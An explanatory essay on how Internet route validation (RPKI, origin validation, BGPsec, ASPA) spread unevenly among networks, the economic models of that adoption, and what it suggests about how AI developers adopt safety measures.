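# Partial adoption of Internet route validation as a precedent for the spread of AI safety measures

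## How networks exchange routes, and what is being compared with AI

The Internet is made up of separately run networks that rely on one another to carry traffic. The protocol that connects them has no built-in way to check whether a network is entitled to the addresses it announces. For about fifteen years, operators have been adding such checks voluntarily, one network at a time, so some networks have them and others don't. AI companies are adopting safety measures in a similarly patchy way. Routing has the longer record, so it is worth asking how much of it applies to AI.

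### Networks, prefixes and routes

An autonomous system (AS) is a network with its own number in global routing, run by one operator such as an Internet provider, a university or a cloud company. *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at over 77,600 in March 2025. These networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to each other which addresses they can reach.

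Networks announce addresses in blocks called prefixes. In the prefix 10.20.0.0/22, the number after the slash is how many leading bits all addresses in the block share. An address has 32 bits, so a /22 leaves ten of them free and holds 1,024 addresses, here 10.20.0.0 to 10.20.3.255. A larger number after the slash means a smaller, more specific block, so a /24 holds only 256 addresses.

Which routes a network passes to its neighbours depends mostly on who pays whom. A customer pays a provider to carry its traffic to the rest of the Internet, while two peers swap traffic without payment. *Securing BGP ASAP* (Furuness, Morris and colleagues) sets out the simplified rules that most studies assume. If a network hears of the same prefix from several neighbours, it prefers a route from a customer, then one from a peer, then one from a provider, because customers pay it and it pays providers. Among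 routes of the same kind, it picks the one that crosses the fewest networks. It passes routes learned from customers to all its neighbours, but it passes routes learned from peers and providers only to its customers, since it has no reason to carry traffic for free between networks that aren't its customers. Real networks sometimes depart from these rules, but nobody has a better general model.

Suppose that AS 64500 holds 10.20.0.0/22. (The addresses are private ones and the AS numbers are reserved for documentation, so the example touches no real network.) It has these neighbours, with providers drawn above their customers:

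```
   AS 64502 ------- peers ------- AS 64503
      |                           |      |
   AS 64500                 AS 64501    AS 64504
   (holder)                (hijacker)  (bystander)
```

AS 64500 announces its /22 to its provider, AS 64502, with a path containing only its own number. AS 64502 adds its number to the front and passes the route to its peer, AS 64503, with the path "64502 64500". AS 64503 does the same for its customers, which receive "64503 64502 64500". A path therefore starts with the network that most recently passed on the route and ends, on the right, with the origin.

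### Why a false announcement works

Now AS 64501 hijacks a quarter of the holder's block by announcing 10.20.1.0/24, which it has no right to announce. AS 64503 receives the announcement from a paying customer and passes it to its peer and its other customer. Each router that receives it then has two entries, one for the /22 and one for the /24. Routers forward each packet using the most specific entry that matches its destination, so packets for 10.20.1.7 go to the hijacker. Path lengths and commercial preferences make no difference, because routers use them only to choose between routes to the same prefix.

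BGP itself gives AS 64503 no reason to reject the announcement. NIST, the US standards agency, notes in draft guidance from January 2025 that the original design had no way to validate a remote network's authority to originate a route, or to verify the messages that neighbours exchange. A careful provider can keep a list of the prefixes that each customer may announce and reject everything else, but the public databases that operators traditionally used to build these lists are unreliable. According to *A survey on securing inter-domain routing* (2021) from APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, those databases had no rule about who could publish what, and they contained both stale and current entries.

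The hijacker would have captured less traffic by announcing the /22 itself. AS 64503 would have preferred the hijacker's route because it came from a customer, and AS 64504 would have followed, but AS 64502 would have kept the direct route to its own customer. A more specific prefix draws nearly all the traffic to the hijacker, instead of splitting it with the legitimate network as an identical prefix does.

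The holder can partly protect itself without new technology. Networks generally refuse IPv4 prefixes more specific than a /24, so AS 64500 could announce its block as four /24s, as Furuness and colleagues suggest. The hijacker would then have no more specific prefix that networks would generally accept, and would again split the traffic with the holder. The drawback is that routers all over the world would hold four entries instead of one.

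### Signed records and origin validation

The main remedy is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), a certificate system that ties address blocks to their holders. Five regional registries hand out address blocks, and each issues certificates for the blocks it has allocated. A holder with a certificate can sign a Route Origin Authorization (ROA), a record of which network may originate a prefix. In the example, AS 64500 signs a ROA that lists the prefix 10.20.0.0/22, a maximum length of 22, and the origin AS 64500. The maximum length limits how specific an announcement may be, and it defaults to the length of the prefix if the holder leaves it out.

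Other networks download the ROAs, check the signatures on an ordinary server, and feed the resulting list to their routers. The routers compare each incoming announcement with the list. This is route origin validation (ROV), and Mohapatra, Scudder and colleagues (2013), in *BGP Prefix Origin Validation*, define it in two steps. A ROA *covers* a route if the route's prefix is the same as the ROA's or lies inside it. A ROA *matches* a route if it covers it, the route's prefix is no longer than the maximum length, and the origin is the AS in the ROA. The result is then

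- valid, if at least one ROA matches the route;
- invalid, if at least one ROA covers the route and none matches it;
- not found, if no ROA covers the route.

The hijacker's /24 lies inside the signed /22, so the ROA covers it. The announcement doesn't match the ROA, because its prefix length of 24 exceeds the maximum of 22 and its origin is wrong. The table gives the results for this and other announcements, assuming that AS 64500's ROA is the only one.

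| Announcement | Path | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.20.0.0/22 | 64500 | Valid | Prefix, length and origin all match |
| 10.20.1.0/24 | 64501 | Invalid | Too specific, and the wrong origin |
| 10.20.1.0/24 | 64500 | Invalid | Too specific, even from the holder |
| 10.20.0.0/22 | 64501 64500 | Valid | The origin appears to be 64500 |
| 10.30.0.0/22 | 64501 | Not found | No ROA covers this block |

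The "not found" result exists because many holders haven't signed anything. Huston and Michaelson (2012), in *Route Validation*, explain that under partial deployment, a network cannot reliably classify a route as invalid just because no ROA covers it. The route may be a hijack, or its holder may not have signed. A network that rejected all such routes would cut itself off from a large part of the Internet, because only a little over half of announced routes had a covering ROA in NIST's count of January 2025. So networks accept these routes, and no network's filtering protects an unsigned block.

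Mohapatra and colleagues forbid router software to drop a route because of its validation result unless the operator has explicitly configured it to do so. NIST lists three policies for operators: log the result, prefer valid routes over others, or reject invalid ones. Preferring valid routes would not help AS 64500, because a preference only decides between routes to the same prefix, and the hijacker's route is the only one to its /24. Only rejection removes the hijacker's route. From here on, "filtering" means rejecting invalid routes.

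### The forged path

Origin validation does not detect a forged path that ends in the authorised origin, as in the fourth row of the table. AS 64501 can announce the holder's own /22 with the path "64501 64500", as though it were directly connected to AS 64500 and were passing on its route. This announcement is classed as valid because the check covers only the prefix, which has the permitted length, and the right-hand end of the path, which is the authorised origin. AS 64503 now has two valid routes to the /22, and it picks the forged one because it prefers routes from customers to routes from peers.

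Mohapatra and colleagues describe the method "more as a protection against misconfiguration" than as security in a strong sense. An attacker can write a well-formed false path in seconds, but a typing error rarely produces one.

Origin validation still limits the hijacker, which must now announce the /22 rather than the /24 and so compete for each network's preference. This protection depends on the ROA's maximum length. Had AS 64500 set a maximum of 24, perhaps so that it could announce smaller blocks later, the hijacker could announce 10.20.1.0/24 with the forged path, pass the check, and take nearly all the traffic again. The mistake was common. The IETF (Internet Engineering Task Force), which standardises Internet protocols, cites measurements from June 2017 in which 84% of prefixes in ROAs that used the maximum-length field were open to this attack.

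### Two ways to check the path

Stopping the forgery requires checking the whole chain of networks, not just its last link. Engineers have tried two ways to do this. One requires each network to prove that the announcement travelled the path shown, and the other checks only whether the path is plausible. APNIC correctly calls the second a weaker test, but it needs far less cooperation.

BGPsec takes the first approach. Each network signs the announcement before passing it on, and the signature covers the receiving network's number. AS 64500 signs the announcement of its /22 to AS 64502, which adds its own signature and sends the result to AS 64503. To pass off "64501 64500" as genuine, the hijacker would need a signature in which AS 64500 sends the route to AS 64501, but AS 64500 never made one. The hijacker can't reuse the signature AS 64500 did make, because it names AS 64502 as the recipient.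 A network that receives a fully valid BGPsec announcement knows that every network on the path chose to pass it to the next.

The proof is lost once the announcement reaches a network that doesn't take part. *BGPsec Protocol* (Lepinski and Sriram, 2017) specifies that a BGPsec router turns the announcement back into an ordinary unsigned one before sending it to a neighbour without BGPsec. If AS 64502 has not adopted the protocol, AS 64500 and AS 64503 gain nothing from each other's adoption. Lepinski and Sriram expected adoption to begin in small groups of adjoining networks, which would grow until they merged.

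Furuness and colleagues point to a second weakness, which is that the hijacker can leave the signatures off. AS 64503 then receives an ordinary announcement, and it can't refuse those while much of the Internet still sends them. It could prefer signed routes, but most operators say they would rank a signature below commercial preference and path length, and the hijacker's route still wins under that ranking in the example. BGPsec therefore catches the forgery only where the receiving network requires signatures, which is practical only once nearly everyone signs. Routers must also do the extra work of verifying a 64-byte signature for every network on the path. No networks were using BGPsec in practice when Furuness and colleagues wrote.

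Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) is the plausibility check. A network publishes a signed list of its providers in the RPKI, and other networks check the paths they receive against these lists. A server does the cryptography beforehand, so the announcements don't change. Under the payment rules above, an honest path climbs from customer to provider, may cross one link between peers at the top, and then descends from provider to customer. If a path goes down and then up again, a customer has passed routes from one provider to another. This is called a route leak and is usually a mistake. The main purpose of ASPA was to stop such leaks, but forged paths also tend to break the up-then-down pattern.

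Suppose AS 64500 has published a list naming AS 64502 as its only provider. AS 64503 then receives the path "64501 64500" from a customer. A route received from a customer should have passed from customer to provider at every step, so AS 64503 checks whether AS 64501 is on AS 64500's list. It isn't, and AS 64503 declares the path invalid. AS 64502 didn't have to do anything. *BGP AS_PATH Verification Based on Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) Objects* (Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues, 2026) states that if the holder publishes a list and the receiving network checks it, the check always catches a forged origin that arrives from a customer or a peer, whatever other networks do.

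Two gaps remain, and both depend on who else has published a list.

If AS 64503 doesn't check, AS 64504 receives the forgery from its provider as "64503 64501 64500". A path received from a provider is allowed to descend, so AS 64504 can't rule out that AS 64501 is a peer of the holder and a provider of AS 64503, which would make the path legitimate. The result is "unknown", which Azimov and colleagues recommend treating as valid. Once AS 64503 publishes a list of its own providers, and AS 64501 isn't on it, AS 64504 can rule out that possibility and the path becomes invalid.

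The hijacker can also lengthen the lie to "64501 64502 64500". The holder's list does include AS 64502, so the first step passes. The second, from AS 64502 up to AS 64501, fails only if AS 64502 has published a list too. The holder's protection thus improves as its providers join, and then their providers, but it starts with the first pair of adopters. I̶n̶

ASPA is much newer than the other measures. Azimov and colleagues' text was still a draft in August 2026, though the working group had agreed on it. Holders can already publish lists. FastNetMon's *ASPA* (2026) reports that the North American and European registries both offered the service by early that year.

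### Signing and filtering are different acts

"Adopting RPKI" involves two decisions, which different parties make for different reasons. Much of the later evidence makes sense only if the reader distinguishes between them.

The address holder decides whether to sign. Signing takes an agreement with a registry and a few entries on a website, since the registries will run the cryptography for those who want it. The main drawback is the risk of a mistake. If AS 64500 has lent 10.20.3.0/24 to a customer that announces it under its own AS number, the new ROA for the /22 makes that customer's legitimate route invalid. NIST therefore advises holders to create ROAs for the smaller blocks first. Signing protects traffic sent to the holder, but only traffic from networks that filter.

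Each network that receives announcements decides whether to filter them. To do so, its operator has to run a validating server, configure its routers, and accept that some invalid routes are legitimate ones with faulty records. When the operator drops such a route, its own users can't reach that destination, and they are likely to complain to the operator rather than to the holder who made the error. The operator also comes to depend on the records being sound. Mohapatra and colleagues warn that an attacker who could insert or delete ROAs might make a legitimate route look invalid and so cause it to be dropped.

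When one operator filters routes, others benefit too. If AS 64503 filters, it drops the hijacker's /24 on arrival, so the route never reaches its peer or its other customer. AS 64504 is therefore protected without doing anything itself, which is called upstream protection. The address holder also benefits, though it has no contract with AS 64503.

Now suppose that only AS 64504 filters. It rejects the /24 and keeps the legitimate /22, whose path runs through AS 64503. It sends a packet for 10.20.1.7 to AS 64503, which accepted the /24 and so forwards the packet to the hijacker. AS 64504 has lost its traffic despite filtering, and its routing table shows nothing wrong. Chen and colleagues call this stealthy hijacking. They add that filtering doesn't cause the loss, since the same traffic would go astray without it, but partial filtering does hide the loss from the victim.

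Signing is also easier to observe than filtering. ROAs are public, so anyone can count who has signed. Networks don't have to disclose whether they filter, so researchers must infer it from how traffic and routes behave. An address holder deciding whether to sign therefore can't easily find out how much protection it will get.

### The AI side of the comparison

In AI, too, separate parties make their own decisions. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train models at or near the highest level of ability. Deployers build or run products that use their own or another company's model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, including to try to remove the safeguards. Laws in some places require some safety measures, but companies decide much for themselves.

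These measures fall into three kinds. In the first, a developer publishes a claim, such as a safety policy, a report of its tests, or a label marking a picture as AI-made. Like a ROA, the claim protects people only if somebody acts on it.

Other measures check something and refuse it if it fails. Developers run classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, and they check who is behind an account before allowing sensitive uses. A social media platform that reads labels and acts on them also fits here. These measures correspond to route filtering, because whoever does the checking bears the burden, including turning away some honest users, and many of the people protected are strangers.

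The remaining kind works only if every party in a chain takes part. One example is a signed history of how a photograph was made and edited. The camera or image generator, the editing program and the website must all preserve it. If any of them strips it out, everyone downstream loses the proof, much as they do when a single network along a route doesn't use BGPsec.

The comparison between routing and AI depends on this sorting. The comparison is not obviously sound, because a router can check a ROA mechanically, while assessing a safety policy requires judgement. A later section tests whether it holds.

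## Economic models of who adopts a shared safety measure

An operator deciding whether to adopt a routing security measure weighs its own costs against its own gains, and counts the benefit to others only if somebody pays for it. Computer scientists and economists have modelled such decisions for some twenty years, and two problems recur in their models. A measure can be worth too little to a network while few others have it (critical mass) or once enough others have it (free riding).

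### Two incentive problems in numbers

Path validation needs a critical mass of adopters because a path counts as secure only if every network on it takes part, including the two at its ends. If a randomly chosen share f of networks adopts, both ends of a path are adopters with probability f², so at most about f² of all paths are secure. This limit is 1% of paths at 10% adoption and 25% at 50%.

A network's gain from joining grows in proportion to f, the share of other networks that have adopted. Suppose secure paths to every other network would be worth 100 to it, and adoption costs 30. When 10% of the others have adopted, joining gains it at most 10, for a net loss of at least 20. The gain doesn't cover the cost until adoption reaches 30%. If every network is in this position, none adopts, although each would be 70 better off if they all did.

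Free riding discourages adoption, because a network that others already protect gains less from its own filter. Suppose a network expects to lose 100 a year to hijacks, and a filter costing 30 would prevent all of it. The filter is worth buying. But if the network's provider already filters, and this has cut the expected loss to 20, the network's own filter can save it at most 20 and is no longer worth buying for the network alone. If the filter would also have spared the network's customers losses of 50, the network has saved 30 by giving up protection worth 70 in total.

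Route filtering has both problems. AS 64504's filter did not protect it while its only provider accepted the false route. If the provider had filtered, AS 64504's filter would have had nothing to catch. A small network with one provider gains little from filtering in either case, so most of the useful decisions are up to the providers.

### Reaching critical mass

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, modeled the critical mass problem in general terms. Each user has a fixed cost of adopting and a benefit that never falls as more users join. Users can wait and see, so each joins only when the benefit of joining the existing adopters exceeds its cost. A group therefore adopts only if its members can join in an order that makes joining worthwhile for each of them at its turn. Often no such order exists, because nobody is willing to go first.

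The size of the critical mass depends on how the benefit of adopting grows as more users adopt. Under Metcalfe's law, each user's benefit rises in proportion to the number of other users. Ozment and Schechter prefer a logarithmic curve, in which the earliest connections add the most value. If full adoption is worth 3 units to a user and adopting costs 0.9 units, the tipping point is 30% adoption under Metcalfe's law and about 8% under the logarithmic curve. Because they assume the logarithmic curve rather than measure it, the model is better for explaining why adoption stalls than for predicting the level at which it stalls.

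They also show that authentication is an especially hard case, because a receiver can't tell a forgery from an honest message whose sender hasn't adopted it. A trustworthy list of adopters solves this problem. ROAs provide such a list for route origins, but BGPsec has no equivalent for whole paths.

Ozment and Schechter list several ways to get adoption started. A government can subsidise adoption, or require it of everyone or of just enough users to reach the tipping point. Designers can bundle the measure with something people already want, or make it useful within a single organisation. Users can agree to adopt together. SSH, a secure protocol for logging in to remote machines, spread easily because a company got nearly the full benefit by switching its own staff. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, the secure version of the web's protocol, but it didn't spread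 much further at the time. In 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 server certificates, against 40 million registered .com names.

Even when everyone prefers the same outcome, an agreement to move together depends on trust. Avramopoulos (2016), in *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt*, models the adoption of secure BGP as a game in which hunters can catch a deer together or a hare alone. In a two-player version, each player gets 10 if both adopt. A player that adopts alone gets −1, and one that doesn't adopt gets 0. Adoption by both players and adoption by neither are both equilibria, meaning that neither player gains by changing its choice alone.

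With these payoffs, a player should adopt if it thinks the other will do so with a probability above 1 in 11. This condition is much harder to meet with more players. If the payoff of 10 arrived only when 30 others all adopted, and each was 90% likely to, the chance of success would be about 4% and adopting would lose money on average. Real path validation is less strict, because a network's payoff grows with the size of the connected group of adopters it joins.

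Avramopoulos suggests two remedies. An insurer could promise to refund slightly more than the cost of adopting if too few others follow, which removes the reason to hold back. Or networks could vote on adoption, with yes votes binding only if every network votes yes. Voting yes is then harmless, much like pledging money to a crowdfunding project that may not reach its target. Both schemes need enforceable commitments and an outsider who can verify who has adopted. Avramopoulos concedes that unanimity among thousands of networks is unrealistic, and suggests that a large enough subset would do.

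### When other people's protection replaces one's own

*A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks* (Lelarge and Bolot, 2008) derives both free riding and critical mass from one model. The model describes the spread of computer worms, but the same incentives apply to routing. Each agent can be infected directly or by a neighbour and decides whether to pay for protection. The outcome depends on how effective the protection is.

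If protection is perfect, each agent that buys it also stops passing on infections, which lowers the risk for the others. In one of the paper's settings, agents have ten neighbours on average, a 1% chance of direct infection, and a 50% chance of catching the worm from an infected neighbour. If protection costs 30 and infection costs 100, the equations give an equilibrium in which about 77% of agents buy protection. The other 23% face a 30% chance of infection, so their expected cost is also 30 and they are indifferent about buying. If about 83% bought protection, the average cost would fall to about 26, but no individual has a reason to be among the extra 6%.

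Now suppose that protection stops direct infection but not infection by neighbours. If nobody else is protected, an agent will almost certainly catch the worm anyway, so protection is worth less than 0.01 to it. If everyone else is protected, the worm can't start at any other agent, so protection is worth 1, the agent's expected loss from direct infection. At any price between these two values, "everyone buys" and "nobody buys" are both equilibria, which is the critical mass problem again.

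A better security product can end up with fewer buyers. When protection is mediocre, agents have to act together to contain the worm, but as it improves, some can rely on the rest. Low adoption of a good measure therefore doesn't prove that people doubt it, and the right remedy depends on how strong the protection is. Getting a few more agents to join can set off a cascade of adoption where protection is weak, but may just let others drop out where it is strong.

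### A forecast that competition would drive adoption

Gill, Schapira and Goldberg (2011) made the most ambitious attempt to avoid these problems in *Let the Market Drive Deployment*. They accepted that security alone would not persuade operators to adopt path validation, so they looked for another motive. Internet providers earn money by carrying their customers' traffic. If secure routes attracted traffic, providers would adopt path validation to earn more, whether or not they cared about hijacks.

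The plan has three parts. Networks that adopt must choose the secure path when two paths are equally good on commercial preference and length. Providers must set up a cheap, one-way version for their stub customers, which are networks with no customers of their own and make up about 85% of all networks. A stub would sign its own announcements but not check anyone else's. Finally, governments or industry groups must persuade a few large networks to go first.

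The model runs in rounds. In each round, every provider compares the customer traffic it carries now with what it would carry if it switched, assuming that nobody else changes. It adopts if

projected traffic > (1 + θ) × present traffic.

The threshold θ stands for the cost of adopting as a share of the profit from carrying traffic. At θ = 5%, a provider with 1,000 units of traffic adopts if it expects to carry more than 1,050 units after adopting.

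Gill and colleagues call the basic situation a diamond. Here is one from their simulations:

```
          Sprint (early adopter)
            /              \
       AS 13789          AS 8359
            \              /
          AS 18608 (stub customer)
```

AS 8359 and AS 13789 offer Sprint equally good paths to the same stub customer, and Sprint's tie-break favours AS 8359. In the first round, AS 13789 adopts secure routing and sets it up for the stub. Its path is now secure from end to end, so Sprint switches to it. By the fourth round, AS 8359 has lost 3% of its starting traffic to competitors such as AS 13789, and it adopts secure routing to win the traffic back. Its traffic jumps to over 125% of the starting level because it can now offer secure paths that others can't. It loses this advantage by about round 15, when most of its rivals can offer secure paths too.

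The main run used a map of 36,000 networks and ten early adopters: Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Akamai, Limelight and five of the largest providers. With θ at 5%, 548 providers adopted in the first round and brought more than 5,000 networks with them, mostly stubs. When the process stopped, 85% of networks were secure, including 80% of the roughly 6,000 providers. Of all paths, 65% were secure, compared with the 72% that f² would give. Only 8% of providers ended with traffic more than 5% above where they had started, because they had all been competing for the same customers. Providers that stayed out lost 13% of their traffic on average, so adoption, which had begun as a way to gain traffic, became a way to avoid losing it.

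The result weakens as costs rise. At θ = 10% and above, the choice of first adopters matters a great deal, and 200 randomly chosen networks achieve less than the five best-connected providers. At θ = 50%, even the 200 best-connected networks bring in only 53% of the total. Market pressure accounts for 4% of those adopters, and the other 96% are stubs that a provider signed up. One reason is that only about a fifth of the choices that networks face involve more than one equally good path.

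About 20% of providers never adopt at any cost level, and most of these are small. Their customers typically have no other provider, so competition for traffic gives these providers no reason to adopt.

Gill and colleagues also found that a provider could profit by turning security off. Providers earn more on traffic arriving from customers than from their own providers, and a secure path can shift traffic from the former to the latter. In one simulated case, an Indian telecoms company gained 0.5% in traffic by disabling security across its whole network. At least 10% of providers could want to disable it for some destination.

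Gill and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient method can be sure of finding even a roughly optimal set of early adopters. *The Diffusion of Networking Technologies* (Goldberg and Liu, 2013) uses a simpler rule, under which a network adopts once it would join a connected group of adopters larger than its threshold. The paper shows that growing adoption outward as a single connected cluster needs at most twice as many early adopters as the best possible plan. A planner would still have to know each network's threshold, which operators do not disclose.

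### The dispute with Randy Bush

On 4 September 2011 the engineer Randy Bush attacked the paper in a post titled *Do Not Complicate Routing Security with Voodoo Economics* on the mailing list of the North American Network Operators' Group. Goldberg (2011) replied the same day under the same title, in a message that Schapira also signed.

Bush first objected that the paper had the economics wrong, because prices had fallen so far that traffic between providers often cost more than it earned. The few providers that did manipulate routing, Bush said, usually did it to shed traffic, not to attract it. Goldberg replied that most providers charge by volume, so more customer traffic means more revenue. Goldberg added that the argument required only that most providers earn some of their income this way, and that falling prices were themselves a sign of fierce competition. Neither side offered figures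 for what a provider would gain. But Bush's point weakens the paper's argument more than Goldberg acknowledged. If the profit on traffic is thin, the cost of adopting is a large share of it. This means θ is high, and in the paper's own simulations market pressure fades when θ is high.

Bush also complained that the paper showed a misunderstanding of security. He thought operators would adopt to stop data theft and incidents like the hijack of YouTube, and that traffic had nothing to do with it. Goldberg answered that the paper contained no theory of attacks because it didn't need one. Its subject was how to spread path validation, assuming people wanted it spread, and any security motive would only help. This is a fair defence of the paper's logic, but it doesn't address what Bush called the largest obstacle, which was that RPKI gives the regional registries power over operators' routing.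 Operators who fear that power have a reason not to adopt, and the model doesn't include it.

The third objection was that the simulations assumed providers prefer routes from customers to routes from peers. Bush said that several of the largest providers had done the opposite for decades. Goldberg replied that no better general model existed. Gilmore (2011) doubted Bush's facts in another reply on the list, after checking well over half of the largest networks and finding that they preferred customer routes for the few customers examined. The other part of the objection was that the simulations neglected the growth of big content companies with many direct connections. Goldberg pointed to runs in which five content companies sent up to half of all traffic, and to a version of the map with thousands of extra connections for them. She also quoted the paper's statement that it could not predict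 how adoption would go.

Later history tests the idea only in part. BGPsec went unused and the cascade never started, but nobody recruited the ten early adopters who were supposed to start it. It is therefore unclear whether competition would have spread path validation from ten networks to 30,000. Getting the first adopters, however, was harder than the plan needed it to be. If deployment costs were low, almost any handful of large providers would have been enough, but no such group adopted BGPsec.

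### Huston's case that secured routing is a market failure

In the APNIC opinion piece *Is secured routing a market failure?* (2022), Geoff Huston argues that it is. The cost of path validation is the same whenever a network adopts it, but the benefit arrives "when the last operator adopts this technology, not the first". Early adopters therefore pay long before they benefit, whereas most technologies that spread quickly reward early adopters.

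Operators also can't pass the cost on. Hardly any customers know what secure routing is, so they won't choose a network for it or pay more to get it. Application providers would benefit from secure routing too, but they already protect themselves with TLS, the protocol underneath HTTPS, which verifies the server's identity and encrypts traffic. HTTPS adoption had stalled in 2006, but by 2022 Huston described reliance on TLS as close to complete. Application providers would need TLS even if routing were secure, since attackers can intercept traffic without changing the routes. Like the network whose expected loss had already fallen from 100 to 20, they won't pay for a second layer of protection.

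Huston concludes that secure routing resembles a public good, which is usually an argument for regulation. If every network had to adopt it, none would be at a disadvantage. But he doesn't think the technology is ready to be compulsory. A national rule would also burden local networks without stopping attacks from abroad.

Huston's argument that early adopters go unrewarded is strongest against BGPsec, but it is overstated even there, because adjoining adopters get some protection among themselves. It is weaker against ASPA, which benefits even the first pair of adopters. How much early adopters benefit depends partly on engineering, so a designer can change it.

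### Races between AI developers

Most formal models of AI safety decisions describe a race. In the first well-known one, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), developers decide once and for all how much safety to sacrifice for speed. In such models, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the wish to finish first can lead developers to give up safety.

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) ask whether pledges can help. They build on a model from *To regulate or not* (2019), in which pairs of developers race for a large prize. Working unsafely avoids the cost of safety measures and is faster by a factor s, but it carries a probability p of a disaster that wipes out the developer's winnings. Developers copy whichever strategy has been earning more.

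With s = 1.5, the model has three zones. If p is below 33%, two careless developers do better than two careful ones, because the gain in speed outweighs the risk. If p is above 78%, carelessness is so dangerous that developers avoid it on their own. In between, both would be better off if both were careful, but carelessness spreads anyway. Punishing all unsafe work helps in the middle zone but does harm in the low-risk one, and a regulator may not know which zone it is in. Han and colleagues therefore let developers choose whether to make a mutual pledge, and punish only those who make the pledge and then break it. In their simulations, this produced more safety in the middle zone than punishment alone, without suppressing useful risk-taking elsewhere.

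This result depends largely on the assumptions that someone can detect a broken pledge and slow down the developer that broke it, and that a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it. If a disaster also hurt the public, some of the risk-taking that the model counts as useful would not be useful.

Newer models assume that a disaster would harm every firm, but they reach different conclusions. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the shared risk cancels out of each firm's decision about when to move. Intuitively, a catastrophe that ruins both firms, whichever moved first, gives neither a reason to move second. Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, two firms can change speed at any moment, and the danger depends on how far the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety research. Which outcome is stable depends on how high the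 risk is.

To illustrate their thresholds, suppose a firm's profit grows at rate 2 with its own progress and shrinks at rate 1 with its rival's, and safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − ½) × (2 − 1) = 0.5. If the hazard from racing is below 0.5, they race, because racing is worth the risk even to the two of them together. A firm whose rival will race regardless gives up more by slowing down, (1 − ½) × 2 = 1, so it slows down only if the hazard is above 1. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and restraint are both equilibria, as in the stag hunt. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built, because a firm that cheats can gain a large lead before its rival notices.

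*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers that each choose how much computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. In the main scenario, they get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs taken from a published scenario, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the developers would race at the assumed speed. The model's results are the gap between racing and a common rule, and the finding that one developer's restraint closes only a small part of that gap because its rivals slow down only part of the way. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which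 six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The Accord provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model the developers keep racing as before.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Paired volunteers chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps in each round. Unsafe moves added to a player's own risk of a setback, which was capped at 10%, 60% or 90%. Raising the cap from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference. The opponent's behaviour mattered more, as the odds of an unsafe move were nearly twice as high after the opponent had made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, although this was statistically significant in only one of the two main analyses. The researchers had not planned these comparisons in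 advance, and volunteers playing for small stakes may behave very differently from a company's board. Still, the pattern fits the models in which each side's restraint depends on the other's.

Competition encourages safety in Gill and colleagues' simulations but discourages it in the AI race models. In the simulations, a provider adopts a safety measure to win business, because Sprint sends its traffic along the secure path when two paths are otherwise equal. That preference drives the whole cascade of adoption. In the race models, a developer drops safety to win the prize, and no customers reward safer developers. Gan leaves customer revenue out of the developers' payoff altogether. Real developers do have customers, and a bank choosing between two equally capable models might well pick the one with better safeguards. How often AI buyers face such a tie, and how they break it, matters as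 much as it did for routing.

Internet routing and AI races also differ in whether early losses can be recovered. AS 8359 lost 3% of its traffic, adopted the measure, and regained all of it within a round. A developer that loses a race for a single large prize can't recover it by changing policy afterwards, so waiting to see what others do is much riskier. This applies mainly to decisions about how fast to build more capable models. Adding a classifier to a product already on sale costs some money and annoys some users, but it need not delay the next model. For measures like that, the traffic models may be the better guide.

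## Simulations of routing security when only some networks adopt it

The economic models are meant to predict who adopts a safety measure, while simulations calculate how much protection a given set of adopters provides. That protection is rarely proportional to the number of adopters. When half of all networks adopt path validation, some destinations become almost immune to forged paths and others gain almost no protection. If AI safety measures work similarly, the number of companies that have adopted one is a poor guide to how safe anyone is.

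### What goes into a simulation

A routing simulation needs a map of networks and links, rules for choosing and passing on routes, a list of adopters, and an attack. The program works out which route each network uses and counts the networks whose traffic goes to the attacker. It repeats this for many pairs of attacker and victim and averages the counts.

Much of the input to these simulations is guesswork. Operators keep their routing policies private, so researchers infer from public data who pays whom and assume that every network follows the payment rules described earlier. They also choose the adopters, for example at random or starting with the largest carriers, whether or not those networks would want to adopt. Most studies pick attackers at random too, whereas a real attacker can look for a weak spot. The results are therefore better for comparing measures on the same map than for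 predicting how far a particular hijack would spread.

### Path validation alongside ordinary BGP

In *BGP Security in Partial Deployment*, Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira (2013) asked whether path validation is worth the effort once every network validates origins. They ran their simulations on a September 2012 map of 39,056 networks. The attacker sends the forged path described in the first section, unsigned, and so claims to be directly connected to the victim.

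Their measure is the average share of networks that keep a legitimate route during an attack. Suppose that V is the number of networks and S is the set of adopters. When attacker m attacks destination d, let H(m, d, S) be the number of other networks that still choose a legitimate route to d. There are V − 2 others, so the score for that attack is

H(m, d, S) / (V − 2),

and the overall score is the average over all pairs of attacker and destination. On a map of 12 networks, if seven of the ten others keep a legitimate route in one attack and five in another, the average is 60%.

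With origin validation alone, the score on the real map is already at least 60%. The attacker can't pose as the origin, which makes the false path one step longer than it would otherwise be, and many networks pick the shorter legitimate path. The 60% is a minimum because it is calculated as if every network that sees a false and a legitimate route as equally good picks the false one.

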